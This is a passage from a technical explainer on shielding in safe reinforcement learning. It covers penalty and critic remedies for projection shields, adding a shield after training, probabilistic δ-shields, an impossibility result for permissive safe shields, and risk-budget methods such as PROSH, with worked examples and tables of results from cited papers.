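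Twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) uses a policy that is deterministic apart from exploration noise, and improves it by following the critic's slope. If the projection is part of the policy, the calculation includes the projection's slope, which is exactly zero in the blocked direction. If the projection is part of the environment, the critic has to learn from data that all proposals above 0.2 have the same value. A perfect critic would be flat there, and the agent would be just as stuck. Real critics are neural networks that fit a smooth curve through limited data, so they often have some slope where the true value has none. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this inaccuracy may help the agent.

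Their experiments on four simulated tasks fit this account. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), steering a point past obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. For TD3, the environment version did clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs of the policy version failed to converge. According to Markgraf and colleagues, Krasowski and colleagues (2023) had reported performance problems from aliasing in the environment version in an earlier benchmark.

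### Penalties on the correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield has to correct the agent:

penalty = w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With w = 1, a proposal of 0.5 is penalised by 0.09 and a proposal of 0.9 by 0.49. The agent can now tell the two apart and has a reason to move towards the safe actions. A fixed penalty for every override would be the same at 0.5 and 0.9, so it would not help in the same way. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with fixed penalties or none. They report that Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, confirmed this on a real quadrotor.

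If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't fix the zero slope. Researchers usually add the squared distance to the actor's training objective instead. That term depends only on the current action, and its gradient shrinks as the proposal nears the boundary. In the example, it would move the proposal toward 0.2 but not past it, so the agent would keep executing an action worth 6.

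Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that learns the discounted sum of all future penalties as a function of the proposed action. Its slope with respect to that action bypasses the projection. The slope also reflects later corrections. If executing 0.2 leads to states where the agent will need more of them, the slope pushes the proposal towards a smaller action, and the proposal can then cross into the safe set.

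The table gives TD3's average return in each task, where values closer to zero are better. For the three methods with a weight w, it shows the best result among the four weights tested.

| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance term | Policy, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
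| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both remedies improved the policy version in every task. In each task, at least one of them matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, according to the paper's statistical tests. The distance term did best in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary, next to an obstacle. The second critic did best in the other three tasks, where the safer actions are mostly also better for the task. However, the policy version took between 3.5 and 12.5 times as long to train.

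The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Choosing the best of four weights by test result favours the three methods that have a weight, and results often varied widely between runs. The quadrotor's improvement from −49.4 to −42.8, for example, is smaller than the second figure's standard deviation of 11.8.

In the environment version, the penalty helped in two tasks and hurt in the other two at all four weights. On the pendulum, the agent without a penalty already needed only about one correction in a hundred episodes, so a penalty could do little to reduce them. At the highest weight, the return fell to −45.5.

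In theory, the penalty should not change which policy is best, because the best safe policy proposes only safe actions and is never penalized, and no other policy gains from the penalty. During training, though, the agent adds random noise to its actions. If the best action is close to the boundary, the noise often pushes the proposed action across it, and if the penalty is heavy, the agent learns to stay farther from the boundary than the task requires. This may explain part of the loss, though Markgraf and colleagues don't test it.

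A2C's return on the pendulum depended heavily on the penalty's weight. It was −177 without a penalty, −25 at a weight of 0.5 and −156 at a weight of 2. With the distance term, it was between −7 and −8 at all four weights. In navigation, every penalty made A2C worse. The overrides that the penalty was meant to discourage rose from 57 per episode without it to exactly 100 at the two highest weights, apparently one at every step. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor returns in this task to the difficulty of weighing the task against safety, and to A2C's already strong performance without a remedy. Neither factor explains why the overrides increased.

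### Does a shield speed up learning?

Koenighofer and colleagues write that shielding often reduces the number of samples an agent needs, especially if rewards are rare, because the agent spends its time in states where it can still succeed. But they add that exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy.

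The first demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues is a case that favours shielding. A drone delivers packages in a grid of buildings while a second drone flies around. In the shield's model, the second drone is an opponent trying to cause a collision. The agent gets a reward for a delivery, a small penalty for each step and a larger penalty for a collision. They trained it with and without a pre-shield for about 100,000 steps, five times each.

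The shielded agent never collided and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward. The hard part of the task was avoiding the second drone, which the shield handled for the agent. The similar final rewards suggest that the pessimistic model did little to reduce the agent's reward here.

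This setup suits a shield well because the pre-shield masked unsafe actions, which prevented problems with aliasing and with assigning credit after an override. Part of the early gap between the two reward curves also comes from collision penalties, which only the unshielded agent receives. That agent may have been learning the delivery route faster than its rewards indicate.

A shield speeds up learning less when an unshielded agent would seldom fail anyway. In the driving tasks of Oh and colleagues, the filter sped up learning less in the Goal task than in the Circle task, where crashes are common. A designer can therefore expect the largest gain when early failures are frequent and end the episode, and when the shield masks actions or the agent gets usable information from each override.

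### Adding the shield after training

Many engineers would prefer to train an agent freely in simulation and add the shield only before deployment. A post-shield makes this possible. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this reduces performance. The paper departs from standard usage by calling a shield that is active during training "pre-shielding" and one added afterwards "post-shielding".

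In their cruise-control task, a car must follow another, which may accelerate or brake at will, as closely as possible without crashing. The researchers trained one agent with the shield and another without it, for 12,000 episodes. The unshielded agent received a penalty of 10 for each safety violation. After training, they added the same shield to that agent and tried four ways of replacing an unsafe action when several safe ones were available. Lower costs are better.

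| Agent and replacement | Cost | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Shield added later, action chosen to minimise overrides | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Shield added later, action chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Shield added later, action the agent ranks highest | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Trained with the shield | 6,912 | not applicable |

All five rows use the same shield, so the rule and any over-restriction add the same amount to the cost in each. The agent trained with the shield reached a cost of 6,912, so at least 3,856 of the cost in the best of the other rows is learning loss, which training with the shield avoids.

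Choosing the replacement to minimise cost saved only about 5% compared with a random choice, while training with the shield saved 39%. This suggests a limit on how much planner-chosen replacements can help. An agent trained without the shield has learned to drive using actions the shield blocks, so it keeps returning to situations where the shield has to intervene. The row with the fewest overrides also has the highest cost, and among the agents shielded only after training, the row with the lowest cost has the most overrides.

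The table covers only one task and one training penalty, and a higher penalty might have produced an agent that fits the shield better. Brorholt and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 1,000 across five systems, including a voltage converter and an oil pump, and found that agents trained with the shield generally did better than agents shielded only after training. When the task was to keep a ball bouncing, agents trained with the shield also learned a simpler policy and converged faster, because they never explored the unsafe states.

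The researchers built their shields from sampled simulations, without a proof of safety, and tested them with agents that acted at random. They found no violations with the settings they used, which in most of the tasks supports a safety probability of at least 99.9995% at 99% confidence. The lack of proof matters little for comparing the agents' performance, since every agent had the same shield.

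Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, in simulation and in real flight. They argue that the separation between controller and filter often reduces performance and robustness and can cause unwanted behaviour such as chattering, in which the control signal switches rapidly back and forth. They improve performance by including the filter in training, so that the controller can learn to account for it.

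### When safety takes extra steps

Some rules require extra actions as well as forbidding others. For example, a robot that could cross a corridor to its goal at once for a reward of 10 may have to look left and then right first. It then crosses on the third step, and at γ = 0.95 the starting state is worth 10 × 0.95², or about 9.03. If a goal that doesn't require crossing a corridor offers 9.5, the robot should go there instead.

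This is a correct response if the delay matters to the operator, and the lost return is one of the rule's drawbacks. But longer sequences also make learning harder. An untrained robot gets no reward until it has completed both checks and crossed, so until then looking left appears to be useless.

Potential-based reward shaping can supply earlier feedback. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a number that measures progress, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

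γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 1 after the first check, 2 after the second and 0 again once the robot has crossed. The two checks then earn extra rewards of 0.95 and 0.90, and the crossing earns −2. The robot gets encouragement as soon as it looks left. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90 − 0.95² × 2 = 0

The same cancellation happens on every route from the start to an end state with a potential of 0, so the robot can't gain by repeating the checks, and the best policy stays the same. Shaping can therefore reduce the learning loss from compulsory steps, but it can't restore the 0.97 of return lost to the delay, and the goal worth 9.5 remains the better choice. An ordinary bonus for each check would not cancel out, and a large enough one would teach the robot to stay at the corridor and repeat the checks forever.

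### What the agent learns if the shield does the avoiding

An agent trained with a shield may never have experienced the danger the shield prevents. Under a mask, it has no data on unsafe actions, so its network's estimates for them are guesses based on similar-looking states. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even agents punished for proposing unsafe actions need the shield after training, since nothing guarantees that the final policy will avoid those actions.

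The number of overrides after training indirectly measures this dependence. An episode in which the shield never intervenes would have gone the same way without it. If the shield intervenes at nearly every step, the agent is in effect relying on it for part of the task. In Markgraf and colleagues' results for the environment version without a penalty, the quadrotor trained with TD3 needed an average of 194 corrections per episode, out of what appear to be 200 steps. A penalty weight of 2 reduced this to 46.

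In energy management, the same algorithm needed 17 corrections per episode without a penalty and none at the two highest penalty weights. At those weights, the agent would have followed the safety rule without a shield in all 70 test episodes. With so few episodes, the true rate of episodes with an unsafe action could still be about 4%, and it could differ under weather or prices unlike those in the test. The average return was lower at those weights, at −20.9 and −23.1, compared with −16.1 without a penalty. The spread between runs was wide, but a lower return is plausible because an agent that avoids the safety boundary by itself needs a margin that an agent relying on the shield does not.

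## Guarantees that allow a small risk

An absolute rule only works if the agent has a region in which it can stay safe whatever happens, and many environments have no such region. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that shares the air with other aircraft. If one of those aircraft behaves very erratically, the drone may have no way to avoid it, so a verifier that treats the other aircraft as opponents may find no safe action at all. The designer can then relax the rule to

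Pr(the agent reaches a bad state) ≤ p

where p is a small number such as 0.01.

Shielding is much harder when the rule allows a small risk. Under an absolute rule, a shield needs only the current state to decide whether an action is safe. The relaxed rule limits a policy's total risk, added up over every way a run might go. Whether a 0.5% risk is acceptable at a given step therefore depends on the risks the agent took earlier and on what it would have done if chance had led it elsewhere. A shield can record past risks, but it can't observe what the agent would have done in situations that never came up.

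### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, independent of what happened before. The probability that it fails at some point in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After 5,000 steps, the total risk is more than 99%. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 steps would require a risk of about one in 100,000 at each step.

With no time limit, an agent will eventually fail if its risk of failure never falls below some fixed level above zero. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a probabilistic rule without a time limit is therefore almost as strict as an absolute one. Designers often limit the risk over a finite horizon instead, such as the length of the mission, the expected life of the battery or the time a safety procedure takes.

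### Judging one action at a time

In a thought experiment by Koenighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action A and a risky action B. The probability of failure within four steps must not exceed 10%, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit. Suppose B fails 8% of the time, and the agent has just taken it and survived.

A shield that forbids B works here, but in other environments this approach can leave an agent with no allowed actions. A shield that allows B only once keeps the total risk at 8%. Koenighofer and colleagues consider such shields conservative and hard to compute, and object that they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. They prefer a shield that allows any action after which the agent could still meet the limit by behaving as safely as possible. But this shield applies the full limit again at every step, so the agent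 can take B four times. If it does, it fails in 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%, of runs. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

Their second demonstration uses shields of this kind. A drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building, and at each move the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The pre-shield allows an action if, after taking it, the drone could keep its probability of crashing within 20 steps to at most ε. The researchers trained agents with ε set to 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and one without a shield.

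The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, a narrow path with a fairly high risk of hitting a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the agents also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With ε at 0, the agent had to fly round a building, which was the longest route, and its final reward was lower. The agents with ε at 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than the other two.

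The absolute rule probably accounts for most of the gap in reward between the zero-risk agent and the agents allowed a small risk, because it forbids the route between the buildings. The unshielded agent could have flown the same route as the agents allowed a small risk, so its lower reward must come from worse learning. As expected, agents with a smaller ε had fewer crashes in training. However, ε limits the risk over the next 20 steps, and the limit resets at each step, so an ε of 0.03 doesn't guarantee a crash rate of at most 3% per delivery.

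A fixed threshold causes trouble when the agent is already in danger. If even the safest action carries a 40% risk, a shield with a threshold of 5% has to block everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield allows action a in a given state if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action)

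where risk(a) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent can still achieve after taking a. At δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options. A verifier can calculate the risks in advance and store them in a table, and the designer can change δ while the system runs.

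In tests with *Pac-Man* and warehouse service robots, Jansen and colleagues found that shielded agents broke the safety rule less often and performed better than unshielded ones. But the δ-shield doesn't limit the total risk either. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example that works like a three-stage drone flight. In each of the first two stages, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash or a detour with none. The last stage has a 10% chance of a crash whatever the drone does. Suppose the limit on crash risk for the whole flight is 20%.

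| Shortcuts taken | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

Before the first stage, the shortcut has a risk of 19% if the drone avoids the second shortcut, and the detour has a risk of 10%. With δ = 0.5, the shield calculates 0.5 × 19% = 9.5% and allows the shortcut. If the drone survives, it faces the same figures before the second stage, so the shield allows that shortcut too. With δ = 0.6, the shield blocks both. The limit permits exactly one shortcut, but no value of δ makes the shield allow exactly one.

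The δ-shield can also be much too strict. If a risk-free action exists, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action with any risk. It does this even if no policy in the environment could exceed the limit.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with a memory could count the shortcuts on the flight. Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield that remembers everything can't solve the general problem. They require two things:

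1. Whatever policy the agent follows, its risk under the shield stays within the limit.
2. If a policy is within the limit already, the shield never changes any of its choices.

A shield that enforces an absolute rule can meet both requirements, as Oh and colleagues prove for a perfect filter. But for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state environment in which no shield can meet both.

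Their example is like a delivery robot in a lift that stops at floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. On either floor, the robot can take a shortcut through an area reserved for people or a longer service route around it. The rule allows the robot to enter a reserved area in at most half of its runs.

| Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Runs that enter a reserved area | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
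| Service route | Service route | 0% | yes |
| Shortcut | Service route | 50% | yes |
| Service route | Shortcut | 50% | yes |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 100% | no |

If a robot takes the shortcut on both floors, the shield has to change its choice on at least one of them, say floor 1, to meet the first requirement. But a robot that takes the shortcut only on floor 1 rides the same lift, gets out on the same floor and chooses the same shortcut, so the shield changes its choice too. This second robot is within the limit, so the shield fails the second requirement. The same argument applies to floor 2. Intervening only in some runs doesn't help, because the shield would still be changing a safe policy.

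The two robots differ only in what they would do on floor 2, so a run that stops at floor 1 doesn't show which robot it is. Someone could tell them apart by reading the robot's whole policy in advance. But Heck and colleagues define a shield as working independently of the agent's policy, and much of the appeal of a post-shield is that nobody has to inspect the agent.

A limit of 50% is unrealistic, but the same conflict arises at lower limits. For example, it arises at a limit of 10% if the robot uses the lift in only 20% of its runs.

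In such environments, no shield is perfect in the sense the no-cost theorem requires. Even with an exact model and unlimited computing time, a safe shield has to block some safe policies, possibly including the best one.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can't observe the other branches, so it has to rely on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues describe one shield that uses a best-case assumption and another that uses a worst-case assumption.

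The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the path the agent has actually followed:

incurred risk = the sum, over all choices so far, of (probability of getting to that choice) × (increase in the lowest achievable risk)

The shield blocks any choice that would push this total above the gap between the limit and the risk of the safest policy. On the drone flight, the gap is 20% − 10%, or 10 percentage points. The first shortcut uses 9 of them. The drone has a 90% chance of reaching the second shortcut, so taking it would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points. That would bring the total to 17.1, so the shield blocks the second shortcut and the risk of the whole flight stays at 19%.

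The optimistic shield thus works well when risks follow one after another. But in the robot's case, the shortcut on floor 1 uses 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, exactly the allowance, and so does the shortcut on floor 2. Each run records only one of the two, so the shield allows both, and the robot enters a reserved area in every run. Heck and colleagues prove that this shield never changes a safe policy. Its safety guarantee is much weaker, since it only ensures that the choices along any single path could belong to some safe policy.

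The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would behave as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It allows risky actions only once the agent has chosen enough safe ones to bring the worst case within the limit. The drone's worst case is 27.1%, which is 7.1 points over the limit. Taking the first detour removes 8.1 points, so the shield then allows the second shortcut. But it blocks the first shortcut even if the drone would have taken the second detour. For the robot, it blocks the shortcut on both floors. Every policy stays within the limit under this shield, but the robot can't use any of the risk that the rule allows.

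### Building a safe shield step by step

A safe shield can let the robot take the shortcut on one of the two floors. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. A shield that allows the shortcut only on floor 1 is saturated, and so is one that allows it only on floor 2. Another saturated shield allows each shortcut with a probability of up to one half.

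Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof doesn't provide a general way to compute one. They approach it gradually, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and a log of the agent's choices:

1. Take the next choice from the log, together with the history that led to it.
2. Calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed this choice.
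3. Add the choice if that risk is within the limit, and otherwise leave the shield as it is.

The shield is safe at every stage and approaches a saturated one as the log grows. The order of the log can greatly affect how much the robot gains. Suppose the shortcut on floor 1 gains the robot 10 compared with the service route, while the one on floor 2 gains it only 1. If the shortcut on floor 2 appears first in the log, the shield adds it and can then never add the one on floor 1. The robot gains 0.5 per run on average instead of 5. The resulting shield is saturated, but it is so restrictive that the robot misses 90% of what it could have gained. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering out less useful choices before building the shield.

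They also describe an online version that needs no log. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then adds it after the episode if that is safe. Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield immediately, so that the agent could use the new choice in the same episode, can be unsafe. For example, in two runs that start from the same shield, the robot could get permission for the shortcut on floor 1 in one and the shortcut on floor 2 in the other, with each run stopping on the floor where it got permission.

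They tested the shields on a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power management task in which a system serves requests before its battery runs out. The table gives some of the results for "greedy" agents, which maximise reward and ignore safety. Each entry shows the share of choices that the shield allowed, followed in brackets by the probability of reaching a bad state.

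| Task and limit | No shield | Absolute shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 100% (12.5%) | 2.0% (0%) | 2.0% (0%) | 20.4% (10.0%) | 20.2% (10.0%) |
| Power management, 5% | 100% (47.9%) | 77.1% (0%) | 100% (47.9%) | 83.9% (4.7%) | 84.8% (5.0%) |
| Smaller drone task, 20% | 100% (24.0%) | 20.7% (0%) | 100% (24.0%) | 53.8% (16.0%) | 65.6% (20.0%) |
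| Larger drone task, 20% | 100% (91.2%) | 16.0% (0%) | 91.5% (13.9%) | 73.3% (19.7%) | 74.3% (20.0%) |

The original δ-shield compares risks by their ratio, and it never allowed a risky choice because every task had a risk-free policy. The additive δ-shield compares risks by their difference. It was too strict in the corridor and had no effect in two of the other tasks, where the agents exceeded the limit. In the larger drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than any safe shield, but a designer can't rely on this result without checking each agent separately. The pessimistic shield was too conservative, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

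The new shields used nearly all of the risk allowance in most of these cases, but they helped less with some other agents. When the agent acted at random in the smaller drone task, even the shield built from a log allowed only 72.2% of choices, the same as the absolute shield. The log was probably of so little use because a random agent seldom repeats a long history.

Heck and colleagues also tried shields without memory, which decide from the present state alone. In power management with a 5% limit, these allowed 84.4% of choices, almost as many as the full version. In the larger drone task, they allowed no more choices than the absolute shield.

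The researchers built the log-based shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour, although most were close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. The experiments did not measure reward. Allowing 65.6% of choices instead of 20.7% could raise an agent's reward a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the extra choices include the ones its best plan needs.

### A budget that the agent divides

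The shield in the lift example lacks information about what the robot intends to do on the other floor. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) has the agent supply this information in advance. The method adds a safety level q to each state, which is the highest probability of failure the agent is allowed from then on. The run starts with q equal to the limit p.

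At each step, the agent chooses how to act and also assigns a safety level to each state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

1. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most q.
2. No next state gets a level below the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from there.

The robot starts with a level of 0.5. Before it enters the lift, it can assign a level of 1 to floor 1 and 0 to floor 2, because the average is 0.5. If the lift stops at floor 1, the robot may take the shortcut, and if it stops at floor 2, it must take the service route. It could also assign 0.5 to both floors and take the shortcut half of the time on each. If the shortcut gains 10 on floor 1 and 1 on floor 2, the first plan earns 5 on average and the second 2.75. Assigning levels is part of the robot's action, so it can learn the better division from reward,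 as it learns to steer.

On the drone flight, the budget also determines how much risk is left after a success. A crash state always has a level of 1. If the drone starts with a level of 0.2 and takes the first shortcut, the first condition becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (level after surviving) ≤ 0.2

so the drone can have a level of at most about 0.111 afterwards. The second shortcut needs 0.19 and the detour needs 0.1. The drone may therefore take the second shortcut with a probability of about 12%, which brings the total risk to exactly 20%. This uses up the last percentage point of the allowance, which a policy that always makes the same choices would have to leave unused.

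Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and its safety level fails with probability at most p. The average level across runs never rises above its starting value of p, and every failed run has a level of 1. If more than a share p of runs failed, the average would exceed p. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the bound also holds for an untrained agent.

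The limit on the probability of failure applies to each episode separately. At a limit of 1%, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may fail in about 100 of them. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that training incurs no constraint violations, they mean that the probability of failure never exceeds the limit. If each failure destroys a robot, a designer needs a much lower limit during training or an absolute rule.

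A second theorem shows that if the verifier has the exact lowest achievable risk of every state, the best policy in the enlarged problem achieves the same return as the best policy of any kind that meets the limit, including policies with a memory, so over-restriction is zero. In practice, the verifier calculates an upper bound on these risks. As the bound approaches the true values, the loss in return shrinks to zero, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. Without that margin, even a tiny overestimate could rule out every policy. This would happen if the limit were 5% and the safest policy had a risk of exactly 5%, but the verifier estimated 5.1%.

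Both theorems assume a finite environment and known probabilities for everything that affects safety, but the agent can learn the rewards from experience. The enlarged problem has more states and actions than the original, so learning may take longer.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this in four small grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 states. They set limits of 0.1% to 5% on the probability of failure, and their agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. In the grid worlds, where reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, its average reward was 1 or almost 1. It also clearly outperformed constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian, which learned to stay within the limits but failed to optimise the reward.

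In two of the grid worlds, the agent had to cross or go round a field of lava while 4% of its moves went in a random direction. An unshielded agent learned almost at once to go straight ahead. The shielded agent took much longer, because it had to find the bridge or the way round. It still ended up with nearly the full reward, so the rule's main drawback in these tasks was longer training.

### Why the two results are compatible

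Heck and colleagues prove that every safe shield must block some safe policies in certain environments, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield preserves the best safe return in every finite environment. The two theorems are compatible because they concern different kinds of agent.

Heck and colleagues consider an agent that submits only a choice of action, or a probability for each action. In the lift example, a robot that takes one shortcut and a robot that takes both submit the same choices on floor 1. With a risk budget, the robot has to divide its allowance between the floors before the lift moves. To take the shortcut only on floor 1, it assigns levels of 1 and 0, and the shield can then allow the shortcut. Taking both shortcuts would require a level of 1 on each floor, an average of 1, which the shield rejects.

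Any safe policy could pass the budget shield unchanged if it declared its own probability of failure from every state it might reach, because these declarations automatically satisfy both conditions. But an existing policy that outputs only actions doesn't make them, so someone would have to add the declarations or train the agent again in the enlarged problem. Adding either kind of shield to a finished agent without that information brings back the conflict that Heck and colleagues describe.

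The budget shield therefore separates safety from learning less completely than an absolute shield does. With an absolute shield, the agent can ignore safety and choose among the allowed actions. The verifier still guarantees the limit under a risk budget, but the agent's return depends on how well it has learned to allocate that budget. For example, a robot that assigns its whole budget to floor 2 is as safe as one that assigns it all to floor 1, but its return is a tenth as large.

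### A budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a risk budget when the environment's probabilities are unknown. It limits the expected discounted cost, rather than the probability of failure, to a budget d, as in a constrained MDP. A neural network called the backup critic learns the lowest expected cost the agent can still achieve after each action.

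The agent proposes several actions and assigns part of its risk budget to each. The shield first raises any amount that is below the critic's risk estimate for that action. If the average amount then exceeds the agent's remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated risk, with just enough probability to bring the average back within the budget. If even that action's estimated risk exceeds the budget, the agent has to take it anyway.

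This limits the expected cost only as far as the critic is accurate. If the critic's largest error is Δ and γ_c is the discount factor for costs, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that

expected cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

as long as the critic considers the starting budget large enough. At γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds up to 2 to the expected cost, and an error of 0.05 adds up to 10. The designer can leave a margin by starting the agent with less than the full budget. Choosing that margin requires a bound on the largest error across all states and actions, which is difficult to obtain for a neural network, especially early in training.

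Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that PROSH preserves the best safe return only if the environment is deterministic. When chance decides the next state, PROSH gives each possible state the minimum budget it needs plus an equal share of whatever is left. In the lift example, both floors would get 0.5 and the robot would earn 2.75, although it could earn 5 by assigning its whole budget to floor 1. They suggest that an agent could learn where extra budget is most valuable, but leave this to future work.

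As in the cliff example, the best policy within an average budget may have to act at random. In one example, it takes a costly action half of the time. An absolute rule blocks that action, and so does a limit on the cost of each run. PROSH can find this policy because it limits only the average cost, which also allows half of the runs to exceed the budget.

The researchers tested PROSH on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the collection that Oh and colleagues used, with three random seeds each. Its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training in the two tasks where a robot had to run fast without breaking a speed limit, and after a few early steps in the two Circle tasks. In these tasks, PROSH earned about as much reward as methods that exceeded the budget. On one of the running tasks, though, a competing method, PPO-Saute, was also safe and earned more.

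In the two Goal tasks, PROSH kept the average cost near or below the budget of 5, but some training runs exceeded it. Constrained policy optimization and FOCOPS earned more reward than PROSH but went over the budget. PPO-Saute stayed within the budget and earned almost nothing. Nobody knows the best return possible within the budget, so these results don't show where PROSH lost reward.

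## What the verifier must know and compute

PROSH's guarantee depends on how accurate its learned estimate is, and the other shields depend on the verifier's model in much the same way. A careful designer therefore models every event that might happen, but each added event can make the shield more cautious, even if that event never occurs in the real environment.

### One step of doubt about the brakes

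Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the brakes of the car heading for a wall respond at once or one step late. The delay adds v metres to the stopping distance, just as a single slip does, so the car is again safe only if d > v(v + 1)/2.

| Speed | Safe from, if the brakes respond at once | Safe from, if they may respond one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 metre | 2 metres |
| 2 | 2 metres | 4 metres |
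| 3 | 4 metres | 7 metres |
| 4 | 7 metres | 11 metres |

A wider set of possible behaviours can never enlarge the safe region, because adding more responses doesn't remove the harmful ones.

Whether the extra distance counts as over-restriction depends on how quickly the real brakes respond. If they respond late, a car at speed 3 and 4 metres from the wall will crash, so the safety rule requires the extra distance. If they always respond at once, the extra distance is over-restriction and can prevent the agent from completing the task at all.

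The car stands 3 metres from the wall and has to deliver a package 1 metre from it. It accelerates, which brings it to 2 metres from the wall at speed 1. Under the original shield, it keeps its speed for one step, brakes and delivers the package. The more cautious shield blocks the step at constant speed, because a car at speed 1 must now be at least 2 metres from the wall. The car has to brake, stops at 2 metres and can't move forward again, so it never delivers the package. If the brakes had responded late, the car would have reached the delivery point under the same braking command.

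### Learning the probabilities from data

A designer can replace some of this guesswork with measurements. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from sampled transitions when the true probabilities are unknown. Its model is a robust MDP, which has a range for each probability instead of a single value. The verifier assumes that an opponent chooses the values within these ranges, and the shield has to keep the risk within the limit for every choice.

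The shield extends the risk budget that an agent divides among the possible next states. The average of the new safety levels must stay within the agent's present level, even under the worst probabilities in the verifier's ranges. The verifier calculates these ranges using Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for finding which probabilities are consistent with an observed count at a chosen confidence level.

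In the drone example, which limits the risk of a crash to 20%, the last stage and each shortcut each carry a 10% risk. Suppose the designer has to estimate these risks from test flights, exactly 10% of which end in a crash, and uses 95% intervals.

| Test flights per manoeuvre | Highest plausible risk of one manoeuvre | Whole flight without a shortcut | Whole flight with one shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
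| 10 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 22.6% |
| 20,000 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

With 10 test flights, even the safest plan might exceed the limit, so the verifier can't build a shield. With 100, the drone may fly but can take a shortcut in only about one run in six. That rises to three runs in four with 1,000 test flights and to every run with 20,000. The true risk of a flight with one shortcut is 19%, regardless of the number of test flights. In a real model the intervals would be wider, because the verifier has to divide its 5% chance of error among all the transitions.

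Counting also can't prove that something never happens. After 1,000 test flights without a crash, the risk could still be as high as 0.37%. The designer must therefore know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability of any possible transition. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, 1,000 flights without a crash are enough to rule out a crash at the chosen confidence level.

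Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit, during and after training. In their experiments, the ranges do so with 95% confidence. The remaining 5%, which is separate from the risk limit, is the chance that the samples produced wrong ranges, in which case every run may exceed the limit.

They also prove that the loss in return shrinks to zero as the data improve. In the favourable case where the verifier has calculated the lowest achievable risks exactly, their bound is

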